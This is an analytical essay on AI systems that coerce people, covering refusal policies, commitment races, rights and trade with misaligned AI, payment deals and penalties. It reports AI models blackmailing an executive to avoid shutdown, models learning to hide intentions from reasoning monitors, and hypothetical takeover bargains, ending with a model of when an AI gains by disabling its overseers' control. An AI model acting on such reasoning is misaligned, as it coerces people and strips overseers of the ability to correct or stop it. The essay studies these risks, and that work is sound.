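Yudkowsky and Soares say that programs are often easier to predict than people. This matters most when the target of a threat is an AI agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that anyone with an agent's code can run it many times on different inputs before dealing with it. They say researchers have hardly studied this with real strategic agents. An attacker with a copy of someone's AI assistant could try thousands of threats on it and send only the one that works, so the assistant would have to refuse very reliably.

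When the target is a person, the AI system has to predict how that person will behave under pressure. A system that has read years of the target's email may do this better than a kidnapper, but its accuracy protects only people who really would refuse. An executive who has announced that he never gives in, but would cancel a shutdown to save his marriage, is worse off against a system that can tell he is bluffing.

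The argument also depends on how much the blackmailer could lose. She stands to lose $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she needs to be more than 99.9 percent sure of payment before she starts. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 faced deletion anyway and had almost nothing to lose by sending an email. A system in that position has reason to try a threat even if it estimates only a one percent chance of success. Refusal would deter it only if success looked practically impossible or a failed threat would leave it worse off. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that the model was continuing a dramatic story, it may not have weighed its chances at all.

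### Commitment races

A coercer might also commit itself to threatening people and carrying out the threats, whatever their policy on conceding. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers "consequentialist" agents, which choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they yield to credible threats unless they are sufficiently worried about their reputation. Each therefore gains by committing itself before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

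Whether an agent commits "first" in this sense depends on how much it has learned about the other side's commitments when it makes its own, not on which side commits earlier in time. A coercer that commits before learning that its target always refuses will not back down when it finds out. This cannot happen in the Mechanical Blackmail, because the blackmailer there examines the victim's disposition before deciding.

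*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two advanced AI systems each rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions define a reasonable bargain mathematically. Roughly, the first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the systems meet many years later, each treats the other's idea of a reasonable request as bullying, and they end up in all-out war. They fight because both refuse to concede and they define a threat differently, even though neither set out to extort anything.

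One objection is that ruinous fights of this kind are rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could commit itself by altering its own code, and that other agents might find its commitments more credible than a human's. Some systems might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about their reputation. He holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that superintelligent systems could resist such pressure by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from escalating.

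The ability to make binding commitments would help both coercers and victims. Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. An AI system might keep promises that people cannot, such as a promise to erase private information completely, and it might make credible threats by the same means. Hammond and colleagues expect ransomware to become more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore the data after payment. A victim who believes that promise has more reason to pay. They also warn that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if the people controlling the weapons can make credible threats tied to complicated demands.

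Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can also defend against threats, and compare this with refusing to negotiate with terrorists. But some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives both sides a reason to hand the decision to a machine. They cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if Soviet leaders were incapacitated. They also describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues want humans kept in the loop where the stakes are high, and suggest research into agents that can renegotiate their commitments. Refusal with those safeguards would be less dangerous but would also deter less, because a coercer would know that somebody could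 still give in.

### Refusing just often enough

Outright refusal may also be harsher than necessary. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a strategy of giving in most of the time but refusing just often enough that making threats isn't worthwhile. The basic form of the strategy is credited to Yudkowsky.

The post begins with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers her only $4. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 when she accepts, so he gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is less than he would have got by making the fair offer. If he offers $1, she accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

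In the post's version of Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other driver swerves and loses 100 if they crash. The fair outcome gives each driver 2. If the other driver swerves with probability p, the committed driver's expected payoff is 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than 2 whenever p is below about 97.1 percent. The threatened driver can therefore swerve 97 percent of the time and still leave the committed driver worse off, on average, than the fair outcome would.

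By the same calculation, the blackmailer in the Mechanical Blackmail loses an average of $1 per attempt against a victim who pays 99.9 percent of the time, because the rare refusals cost her so much. If she mistakenly sends such a victim a letter, the victim can expect to lose about $2,000, compared with $1,000,000 under a policy of always refusing.

However, this works only because the blackmailer loses so much by carrying out the threat. If a coercer loses nothing by making or carrying out threats, even a tiny chance of a concession makes them worthwhile, so the victim has to refuse every time. The victim also needs to know the coercer's payoffs to work out the right probability, and the post advises refusing outright when they are unknown. The milder strategy would therefore often mean refusing every threat from an AI system whose aims nobody has established.

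A commenter on the post raised another problem: a proposer who can try again might open with a 9–1 split, which the responder accepts about half the time, and settle for an even split otherwise, averaging about 7. The reply was that the responder should reject opening offers and explain her strategy. Another commenter pointed out that a threatener has as much incentive to ignore the target's policy as the target has to ignore the threat, so the strategy may not end the commitment race.

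The post also recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even though a stone cannot respond to incentives. One commenter objected that anyone would get out of the way of a rolling boulder. The reply was that people should dodge natural boulders but not ones that somebody set rolling because they expected people to dodge. A coercive AI system could be like either kind of boulder. If the blackmail in Anthropic's tests came mostly from internet text about evil AI, as the company believes, nobody built the system to profit from concessions, and giving in to it would be more like dodging a natural boulder. But someone who sees executives give in might release such a system on purpose, and the next victim may be unable to tell it from one that nobody designed to blackmail.

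### What a concession teaches the system

A second argument for refusal holds even if the coercer has no foresight. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score depends only on whether the task succeeded, and the model succeeds more often because people concede to its threats, training will make threats more common.

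Training will favour threats only if they score better than the other tactics the model tries. The experiments by Smith and colleagues suggest when that might happen, although they only tested models that had already been trained. When two agents were arranging a meeting, coercion did far better than fair negotiation, so a developer who rewarded only getting the preferred time would be training the agent to coerce. When a reviewer had a written policy to apply, deception did better than coercion, so rewarding approval would favour lying. If everyone refused threats but remained easy to fool, the same kind of training would produce models that deceive.

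The argument is weaker once a model is in use, because a model doesn't normally learn permanently from a single conversation. Cancelling a shutdown doesn't change the model's parameters. The concession could still affect later behaviour indirectly. A developer might train the next model on records of successful tasks without checking how the agent succeeded, or the agent might save a note about what worked. Users also tend to keep agents that get results, and Hammond and colleagues list this kind of selection among the sources of undesirable behaviour. News of successful AI blackmail would probably also end up in later models' training data.

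The closest research to the idea of training a coercer through one's own responses is opponent shaping, in which one agent acts to influence how another updates its strategy. Hammond and colleagues reported that it had worked only with relatively simple agents and environments, and that nobody had yet transferred it to agents built on language models.

Developers can also discourage threats more directly, by penalising them during training whether or not the victim gives in. Anthropic greatly reduced blackmail in its tests without changing how any victim behaved. If the company is right that the behaviour came mostly from pre-training, the best-documented case of AI coercion did not begin with concessions. The training argument is strongest when developers look only at an agent's results or don't mind how it gets them.

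### What a concession hands over

A concession may also leave the coercer better equipped for its next demand. Lohse and Nyga found that attacks in West Africa rose after two ransom payments to a jihadist group. An AI system could use money to rent computing power, or use access to one network to reach others. If the executive in Anthropic's scenario had cancelled the shutdown, the system would still have been running and still had the information about his affair. It could also have threatened to reveal that he had put his own secret ahead of the company's decision.

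Suppose a coercer threatens $1,000,000 of harm and first demands $1,000. Each payment strengthens it, so it doubles its next demand. The tenth demand is for $512,000, still well below the threatened harm, so a victim who looks only at that demand will pay. The ten payments then total $1,023,000, more than the harm they were meant to prevent.

How much this matters depends on the concession. Getting its preferred meeting time hardly makes an agent stronger. Some concessions can also be reversed. The executive could cancel the 5 p.m. wipe and have a colleague disconnect the system at six. This argument therefore supports a rule against handing over money, access or control better than a rule against conceding anything. A defender of the blanket rule could answer that people under threat are bad at judging which concessions are harmless, and that coercers can learn what to ask for from every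 exception. Neither rule would forbid trading with an AI system that makes an offer instead of a threat.

### How to test whether refusal deters AI systems

Researchers could test the argument from prediction by adapting the blackmail scenario. They would vary only the executive's record in the emails, so that he has given in to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the earlier threats. If models take expected refusal into account, they should make fewer threats to an executive who has refused more often. The drop should be larger when the system would lose something, such as access, if its threat failed. With 100 runs of each version, a fall in the threat rate from 80 to 60 percent would be hard to attribute to chance.

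Even if models clearly made fewer threats after reading about a no-concessions policy, they might be taking it as an order rather than expecting threats to fail. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much less often when its instructions forbade it. To separate these explanations, the emails in one version should show that the executive would refuse to concede but not forbid threats, and in another they should forbid threats but show that he would give in. Researchers would also have to count sabotage, deception and the release of damaging information without a demand, because a model that stops making threats may turn to those instead. The scenarios should also be unfamiliar, so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests.

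To test the training argument, researchers could train copies of one model with simulated partners who concede at different rates, then compare how often the copies threaten new partners in unrelated tasks. To look for commitment races, they could let a model choose whether to read the target's policy before deciding whether to threaten. If models often read that a target would refuse and threatened it anyway, or committed to a threat without reading the policy, announcing a policy of refusal would do little to prevent the first threat.

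## The case for bargaining with AI systems

A no-concessions policy still allows honest trade. But under current law an AI system can't own anything or hold anyone to a promise, so it has no lawful way to get something its owner doesn't want it to have. Supporters of bargaining think a system that could gain from honest dealing would have less reason to use threats or force. They worry that refusing to deal with AI systems at all may cause the conflict that humans fear.

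### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) give the most developed version of this argument. They consider AI systems that are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from what people want, that can anticipate what others will do, and that are moderately powerful. People could control a much weaker system without offering it anything, and a much stronger one could overpower people whatever they offered.

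If an AI system's goals overlap by 40 percent with those of the company that owns it, the company would prefer a system with 80 percent overlap, so it has reason to delete or retrain the first one. The system can foresee this and has reason to prevent it. Because police and governments would side with the owner, the system also has reason to disable them. Salib and Goldstein call a decisive move by either side an attack, and human attacks include shutdown, retraining and total control. They illustrate the incentives with invented payoffs.

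| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

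Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games, such as Chicken, might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Anthropic's blackmail tests give some support to using the prisoner's dilemma, since the AI systems blackmailed nobody when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. But Anthropic later curbed the blackmail through training, without offering the systems anything in return, so a system that faces shutdown does not necessarily behave like a player in the prisoner's dilemma.

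### Why an AI might not believe a promise to keep it running

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a legal right not to be switched off. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans could still make the AI work for them, but the law would penalise them for deleting it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI then gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from mutual attack, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so neither side attacks.

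This peace depends heavily on the payoffs. If a side that attacks alone gained 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, but an AI that humans leave alone gains by attacking, so no version of the right produces peace with these payoffs.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe the promise. Anything the AI gained from the right would come at humans' expense, so humans would always have a reason to repeal it. They would be most tempted to do so if the AI were growing stronger, because they would expect to have to concede more later. An AI that expected a repeal would attack first.

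*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) defends a compromise in which AI systems have rights but humans can still shut them down after due process, much as courts settle conflicts between human rights. Requiring a hearing might make the promise of rights easier to believe, since a company could no longer delete a system on its own authority, but humans would still run the court. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further by giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. To the worry that an AI might accept these rights and then turn on people, it replies that AI systems would also want the law to protect them from one another. That gives an AI a reason to want some legal order, though not necessarily one that includes humans.

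### How trade might change the game

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems rights that corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Both sides gain from a trade like this, so humans have less reason to take away the AI's right to make contracts.

A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because whoever won a war would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract for a single vaccine, and the two sides can then sign another contract. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

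They leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If there were a 0.1 percent chance after each trade that trading would end for good, each side could expect 1,000 trades worth 3,000 in total, which is less than it would gain from a surprise attack. On their numbers, the chance of trade ending has to stay below 0.06 percent per trade. The numbers are only illustrative, and the risk could be higher if the trades were more valuable, but the argument works only if both sides expect a long and profitable relationship.

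Humans and AIs also need to trust each other. Even when trade would be best for both, a side that expects an attack should attack first, because it then gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think that granting AIs the rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. They cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious violence today, as evidence that trade promotes peace. The comparison may not hold for AIs, because an AI might be able to replace people, while neither community could cheaply replace the other.

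Whether people would still have anything to sell depends on comparative advantage, which means giving up less than someone else would to do a task. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. But if it were short of energy, it might prefer to take the energy people need to live.

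### When a settlement is possible

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, argues more generally that conflict usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, so an AI with different goals would probably rather negotiate than fight. According to a comment in *the argument for near term human disempowerment through ai*, a forum discussion in which Barnett took part, this has little to do with the two sides' values. Simple economic models treat people as having entirely separate aims, and people mostly trade with each other anyway.

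Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40 percent to war. These splits make up the bargaining range.

If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99 percent, it can expect about 79 percent of all resources from fighting, and humans can expect about 1 percent. The war would still destroy the other 20 percent, so both sides would still prefer some splits to fighting. *freeing thucydides*, a post about conflict between countries, likewise argues that a settlement is not ruled out just because a dominant power is almost certain to win.

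But the settlement may leave humans too little to live on. The table shows how the bargaining range shrinks and disappears if humans need at least 25 percent of all resources to survive.

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least the AI would accept | Most humans could get | Range for the human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% | 25–28% |
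| 95% | 20% | 76% | 24% | None |
| 99% | 1% | About 98% | About 2% | None |

With 20 percent destroyed, the range disappears once the AI's chance of winning exceeds 93.75 percent. In the last row, the AI can also win without much damage, which leaves humans almost nothing to bargain with. Critics of Barnett's argument make this point about the AI's best alternative to an agreement. They argue that humans can't get more from a settlement than the AI would lose by defeating them. A smaller share might still keep some people alive, but that would be a poor reason to build such a system.

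Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach this position. It would need cheap weapons that killed people but spared everything of value, and that worked too fast for people to destroy resources in response. They suggest that humans could keep war highly damaging to an AI by preparing to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt humans.

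A settlement also has to hold when the balance of power changes. An AI with even odds of winning a fight might accept half of all resources, but once its odds reach 90 percent, it can expect 72 percent from fighting and will want to renegotiate. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight while the odds are even. Trade could make the problem worse, because an AI could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the AI rights only on the condition that it doesn't build up its power to harm people.

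They conclude that rights would still be more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because without them conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that without rights, humans would lose half of all early conflicts, and that with rights, the chance of conflict would be 40 percent but humans would be certain to lose. If conflict is certain without rights, granting them lowers the chance of defeat from 50 to 40 percent. But if the chance of conflict without rights is only 30 percent, granting them raises the chance of defeat from 15 to 40 percent.

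### A settlement that is also a threat

*Agenda*, a proposal for building the means to trade with partly misaligned AI systems, describes a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of taking over the world. It tells its developers that it won't attempt a takeover if they don't try to delete it, and suggests that humans keep 80 percent of everything and it gets the rest. The developers might then reveal defences that cut its real chance to 5 percent, and the two sides would agree on a smaller share for the AI.

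Unlike trading a vaccine for computing power, this is a threat, even if the AI words it politely, because the AI will try to seize power unless humans concede. A no-concessions policy would forbid the deal. Yet if a war would again destroy 20 percent of everything, humans could expect to end up with 64 percent if they refused and fought, compared with 80 percent if they conceded. Refusing would make sense only if the AI was bluffing, if conceding would invite enough further threats, or if a firm policy would have stopped the AI from making this one.

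These figures are the best argument against refusing every threat, but they depend on the AI keeping its promise and on both sides knowing its real chances of success. They also describe a far more dangerous system than the ones in the blackmail tests, where an executive who refuses to cancel a shutdown risks the exposure of an affair rather than a war.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Some proposals would offer an AI system payment before it makes any demand. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the idea of offering money or computing power to a scheming model (one that secretly works against its developers) if it does its job in good faith or turns itself in. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that such a model might prefer a deal to attempting a takeover.

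Suppose a model values a successful takeover at 100, thinks it has a 2 percent chance of success and expects to be deleted if it fails. It would do better to accept a guaranteed payment that it values at more than 2. But if it sees only a one in four chance that the developers will pay, they have to offer more than 8. A model may also expect the developers to delete it as soon as it confesses, or to store it indefinitely, and in either case it couldn't use the money. For this reason, some people who favour payment also want AI systems to have enforceable property rights.

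Paying a model for disclosure differs from paying a ransom because the developers get information they didn't have, rather than relief from harm the recipient has threatened. They can also offer the payment to every model before any of them makes a threat. If the policy works, it encourages more disclosures, whereas paying ransoms encourages more threats.

Developers may not be able to tell whether they are buying information from a model or paying it a ransom. A model that asks for money to reveal a security flaw it has found is selling information, assuming that finding flaws isn't already its job. But if it planted the flaw and will leave it in place unless someone pays, the payment is a ransom. Even a payment scheme set up in good faith could reward a harmless model for claiming to have been dangerous.

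### Telling a threat from an offer

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how the listener would have fared without it. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed using the normal and expected course of events as the baseline. To tell whether an AI system is making a threat or an offer, people therefore need to know what it was already expected to do, as well as what it said.

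| What the AI system says | What it was already expected to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep me running next month and I will work well" | Stop work at the end of this month | Offer |
| "Keep me running next month and I will work well this week" | Work well this week anyway | Threat to work badly |
| "Keep me running or I will leak this" | Keep the information confidential | Threat |
| "Keep me running and I will not report this fraud" | Report fraud to the auditors | Offer, in effect a bribe |

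The last case shows that people should still refuse some offers. If the system had been expected to keep quiet about the fraud, its warning that it would go to the auditors unless it stayed on would be a threat, even though reporting fraud may be right.

The baseline is less clear when a system has been secretly underperforming and proposes to work properly if the company keeps it running. The company would be better off than it has been, but no better off than it was entitled to be. Nozick discussed a similar case, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the one the recipient prefers should count. By that standard, the underperforming system is making a threat, because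 the company would rather have had good work all along.

The same question arises when humans make the proposal. Under current law, an owner can delete an AI system at any time, so "work well and we will keep you" looks like an offer. Salib and Goldstein write that if humans were free to destroy AI systems, humans' contract offers would "resemble threats much more than bargains". They judge the proposal against how they think the law should treat an AI, and giving AI systems the right to sue would make that treatment the legal baseline too. They give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which extorted money from wealthy Jewish merchants by threatening to prosecute them. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover loans from people the Inquisition had imprisoned.

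### The price of looking dangerous

The main objection to bargaining is that an AI able to trade may learn that looking dangerous gets it better deals. If war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, an AI with a 20 percent chance of winning can hold out for at least 16 percent of them. If it can convince people that its chance is 50 percent, it can hold out for at least 40 percent. So it gains by exaggerating its power, and more reliably by becoming more powerful. Developers who reward a model for the deals it gets could train it to do both.

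A developer could set the terms before any system makes a threat. It could publish what it will pay for each kind of disclosure or service, base each price on usefulness to people, and offer every system the same terms. A system that threatened someone would lose its right to payment. Systems would then earn nothing by looking dangerous, and the developer could bargain with them while refusing to concede to threats.

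Fixed terms would not satisfy every system, though. Suppose the published payment is 10 percent of all resources, a figure set unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. An AI with a 5 percent chance of winning a war can expect to get 4 percent by fighting, so it accepts. One with a 15 percent chance can expect 12 percent, so it does better to refuse. The developer could raise the payment to 13 percent, but it would have to pay every weaker system that much too. If it raised the payment only for the stronger system, it would again be rewarding danger. If AI systems expect the developer to make such exceptions for any system that is dangerous enough, they have a reason to become more dangerous even when its terms are published.

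## Whether an AI system can be punished

Jenkins found that kidnappings decline when the authorities catch the kidnappers and break up their gangs. He told The Times of Israel (*Shunning hostage-takers does nothing to discourage them, expert says*) that destroying the groups is the only solution, because kidnappers gain whether or not anyone meets their demands. If Jenkins is right, refusing to concede is a weak policy without enforcement, and it would be even weaker against a coercer nobody could punish.

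The earlier example shows how much weaker deterrence could be against an AI system. The kidnapper in that example could win a ransom of 100, gained a side benefit of 5 from any attempt, spent 10 on it and faced an expected penalty of 30. An AI coercer might face no penalty and spend very little on each attempt, since it can write a threatening email in seconds.

| Coercer | Cost of an attempt | Expected penalty | Break-even payment rate |
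|---|---|---|---|
| The kidnapper | 10 | 30 | 35% |
| No penalty | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| No penalty, cheap attempts | 1 | 0 | None: threats pay even if nobody concedes |
| Cheap attempts, same penalty as the kidnapper | 1 | 30 | 26% |
| Cheap attempts, severe penalty | 1 | 104 | 100% |

Without the penalty, the coercer would still break even if 19 victims in 20 refused. If each attempt also cost only 1, the side benefit of 5 would leave the coercer with a gain of 4 even when the victim refused. The figure of 5 comes from kidnapping, however. At the same cost, an AI coercer that gained nothing from a refused threat would break even if one victim in a hundred gave in.

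The last two rows show what enforcement could do. An expected penalty of 30 raises the break-even rate back to 26 percent even though attempts have become cheap, and with a penalty above 104, a threat loses money even if every victim gives in. Enforcement can have this effect on an AI system only if something counts as a penalty for it.

### Systems that want neither money nor freedom

Courts mostly punish people by taking their money or their liberty. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that neither penalty has an obvious equivalent for AI agents, which do not by default value wealth or personal freedom. Damage to reputation may not deter them either. Ending an agent's authority to act is still possible, but it may be expensive if people depend on the agent, and a capable agent may resist. Kolt also points out that agents often do harm because they are incompetent, which a penalty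 would not fix.

Developers could try to give AI agents the missing motives. Kolt thinks this could backfire, because an agent that valued its own wealth would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled its user's money. An agent that valued its freedom would have reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop a misbehaving agent.

The blackmail tests complicate Kolt's claim about what agents value by default. Claude Opus 4 threatened an executive to stay running, even in the version that gave it no goal. A system that acts to stay running has something to lose, so in principle its developer could use shutdown as a penalty. But the same motive led to the blackmail, which supports Kolt's warning about building that motive into agents.

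An agent that makes a threat to get something has a goal, at least for the length of the task, so a penalty could block that goal instead of taking away money or freedom. For example, an agent might threaten another to get its preferred meeting time. If the calendar software cancelled the meeting whenever it detected a threat, the agent making the threat would not get that time. This would deter the agent only if it knew about the rule and took it into account.

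### What penalties might teach

This year's incidents show little sign that AI agents take penalties into account. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compared 11 families of criminological theory with 18 incidents that developers, investigators or victims documented between February and September 2026. It found nothing that corresponds to classical deterrence, in which people hold back because they anticipate punishment. The agents also bore none of the losses from their misconduct, which fell on developers, testing partners and victims.

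This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it may seem. Lemieux and Abouzeid chose incidents in which an agent had broken a rule, and they acknowledge that their data include no cases in which an agent obeyed one. An agent that held back because it expected a penalty would therefore be missing from the data. Nobody appears to have warned these agents of any penalty, either.

Lemieux and Abouzeid's second finding is more worrying. Offenders sometimes respond to a penalty by changing how they offend, like a drug dealer who moves indoors when patrols increase. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence. Lemieux and Abouzeid see a parallel in a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving. Anthropic likewise found that grading pressure on one model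 line's reasoning had "substantially damaged" the company's ability to monitor it. Lemieux and Abouzeid consider the effect of training established, but not the idea that models and human offenders evade penalties for the same reason.

A developer who penalised every email that contained an explicit threat might therefore end up with a model that hints at the threat, or one that leaks the secret without warning. Lemieux and Abouzeid propose keeping the behaviour that developers penalise separate from the signals they use for monitoring. A developer could penalise a threatening email, for example, but never grade the reasoning that preceded it.

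Penalties can also affect the overseer. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies an economic model of crime to a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains an extra g by misbehaving but loses D if audited, where D is the difference between the reward for good behaviour and the penalty for bad. It does equally well by behaving or misbehaving when the auditor checks a share g/D of its answers. With g at 0.5 and D at 2, that share is 25 percent.

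Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching misconduct and loses 0.1 for each audit, plus another 0.2 for a false alarm. It is then indifferent about auditing when the solver behaves well (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) = 75 percent of the time. If the developer doubles the penalty D to 4, audits fall to 12.5 percent, but the solver still misbehaves a quarter of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues note that training will not necessarily settle at this balance point, and they propose adjusting the rewards as the two models adapt. On a small language model, their method reduced false answers in programming tasks by as much as 52 percent. That is encouraging for the use of penalties in training, but inventing code is very different from blackmailing people. The solver also learned from penalties it had received, rather than holding back because of a warning.

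### The case that AI systems would respond to sanctions

Economists have a general reason to expect deterrence to work on AI systems. Whatever a system's ultimate goal, it will achieve more of it by choosing means that leave it with more resources. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or spend resources to punish the theft, for instance by limiting the AI's electricity and computing power or revoking its internet access.

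Suppose the AI values buying the zinc at 6, getting away with theft at 10 and theft followed by punishment at −5. If accepting the loss would be worse for people than punishing the AI, they will punish it. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If punishing it would be worse for them than the loss, they won't, so the AI steals. Thompson extends the argument to blackmail and concludes that credible sanctions may be enough to make a moderately powerful AI cooperate.

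In Thompson's model, people always know about the theft. If they punished it only some of the time, the AI in the example would steal unless the chance of punishment exceeded about 27 percent. Blackmail may be hard to punish that often, because victims who give in have reason to keep quiet. If one victim in five reported the threat and the authorities punished every reported case, the AI would still do better by blackmailing.

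Victims may also be unwilling to punish an AI system. A hospital that relies on one to run its wards might lose more by suspending it for a week than it lost to the extortion. The hospital could have the system suspended automatically after any confirmed threat, which would make the punishment more credible but false accusations more damaging.

Thompson accepts that sanctions would fail against an AI far stronger than any government. People could still respond by producing less. Suppose that taking everything would give the AI 10 now but only 1 in each later period, because people would stop producing much, while a moderate levy would give it 6 every period. The AI would choose the levy if it valued a gain one period later at more than about 44 percent of the same gain now. The weaker side can punish the AI by producing less, but this works only as long as the AI needs what people make, and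 they would still be handing over tribute.

*Hard AI Crime*, a legal paper by Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), reaches a similar view of deterrence. It considers a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that nobody can meaningfully blame the agent, but that sanctions can deter it because it treats them as costs. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a research project on the same problem, suggests building a legal compliance mechanism into the agent's decision-making. Such an agent might subtract $3 million from the expected value of any trade it judged to be manipulation.

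A built-in penalty would answer part of Kolt's objection, since the agent need not value money or freedom for their own sake. But the developer would have to reliably control what the agent tries to avoid, and a developer who could do that could probably train it not to blackmail people in the first place. The main advantage of a built-in penalty is that it might cover offences nobody had thought to forbid, provided the agent recognised them as offences.

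### Taking away access

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes sanctions modelled on the penalties for price-fixing cartels. An agent that breaks the rules could lose its communication channels, its shared memory or some of its software tools. A platform could also restrict whom the agent deals with, suspend it for a time or ban it permanently. Applied to coercion, these sanctions would have some value even if the agent didn't care about them, because removing its access to email, for example, would stop it from sending threats that way.

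Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which simple pricing agents learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply, approaching zero as the penalty grew. Like Agarwal's solver, these agents learned from repeated penalties. A language model that reads a warning once would have to infer that the threat was no longer worth making.

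A ban also has to keep applying to the same AI system, but a developer could alter a banned model by one percent and release it under a new name with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues say there is no accepted rule for when a modified agent becomes a new one. A platform could avoid this problem by banning the developer or the account holder, but that would penalize a person or company rather than the AI system.

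### Shutdown as a penalty

Shutdown looks like the most severe sanction available, and the blackmail tests suggest that some models act to avoid it. But it may provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward for each step it runs. If the AI cooperates, it faces a probability p of shutdown at every step. It can instead confront its overseers by permanently disabling their control, at a one-off loss of C.

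The AI discounts later rewards by a factor γ. If γ is 0.99, a reward at the next step is worth 99 percent of the same reward now. Cooperation is worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)), where p is the risk of shutdown at each step. Confrontation is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C, where C is the AI's loss from confrontation. With γ at 0.99 and p at 1 percent, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation 99 − C. The AI therefore does better by confronting than by cooperating if C is less than 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward.

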